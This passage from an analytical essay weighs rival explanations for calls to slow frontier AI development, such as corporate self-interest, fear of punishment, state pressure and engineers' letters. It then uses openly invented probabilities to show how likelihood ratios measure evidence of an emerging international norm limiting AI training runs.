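The companies' calls for a slowdown in September 2026 have several rival explanations. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) suggests that a slowdown could delay stricter laws, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could also keep out smaller and Chinese competitors. A pause would give the companies time to recover their costs, or a respectable excuse if their models stopped improving.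 The idea that they needed an excuse fits poorly with Anthropic's disclosure two months later that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The other explanations are harder to dismiss, and executives could have had those motives while also being sincerely worried.

Fear of punishment could produce a great deal of restraint without a norm. Scher informally estimates that making frontier AI research illegal would cut it to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level. Even a drop that large would not show whether researchers thought the work was wrong.

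Governments might also hold back out of self-interest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses game theory to challenge the assumption that a pause must be against a state's interests. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. If so, a government could abandon restraint as soon as it stopped trusting the monitoring, even if its view of what was right had not changed. The best evidence against a purely self-interested explanation would be records of officials rejecting a secret training run that they believed they could control and hide.

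Pressure from other states is a partial exception. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. If China accepted a limit under that threat, its acceptance could still be part of a norm cascade, because in the original model sanctions are one way states socialize holdouts. But it would be poor evidence of internalization unless China kept to the limit after the threat had gone.

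Engineers' behavior is especially useful evidence because they often know about a training run before outsiders do. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, discuss an open letter in which AI company employees asked governments to "pace" frontier development. Signing a letter that asks for everyone to slow down is easier than refusing an assignment, because an engineer who refuses may lose their job. But refusals will become less informative if AI systems take over most of the work, since a company could then replace the few people who object.

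### A weak and a strong observation

A researcher can use likelihood ratios to decide how much weight to give each of these observations. Suppose the researcher thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the training limit has begun to cascade, or odds of 0.25 to 1. All the probabilities that follow are invented.

A company then delays a training run by three months and says it needs time to improve safety. If the norm were cascading, the chance of such an announcement might be 40 percent. If it were not, the chance might still be 30 percent, because late chips and software failures also cause delays. The ratio is 0.40/0.30, or 1.33, which raises the odds to 0.33 and the probability to 25 percent.

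Suppose that, instead of the delay, an American company openly exceeds the limit and the American government stops the run, although Chinese companies continue theirs. The chance of that response might be 30 percent if the norm were cascading and 3 percent if it were not. The ratio is 10, so the odds rise from 0.25 to 2.5 and the probability from 20 to 71 percent.

A plausible rival explanation could greatly weaken this evidence. If the company's chief executive had just quarreled with the president, the government might have had a 15 percent chance of stopping the run even without the norm. The likelihood ratio would then fall to 2, and the probability would rise only to 33 percent.

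If the government did nothing about the breach, the ratio would be 0.70/0.97, or 0.72, and the probability would fall from 20 to 15 percent. The fall is small because the researcher expected the government to do nothing in most cases even if the norm were cascading. Several unpunished breaches would be stronger evidence against a cascade, particularly if different administrations had ignored them.
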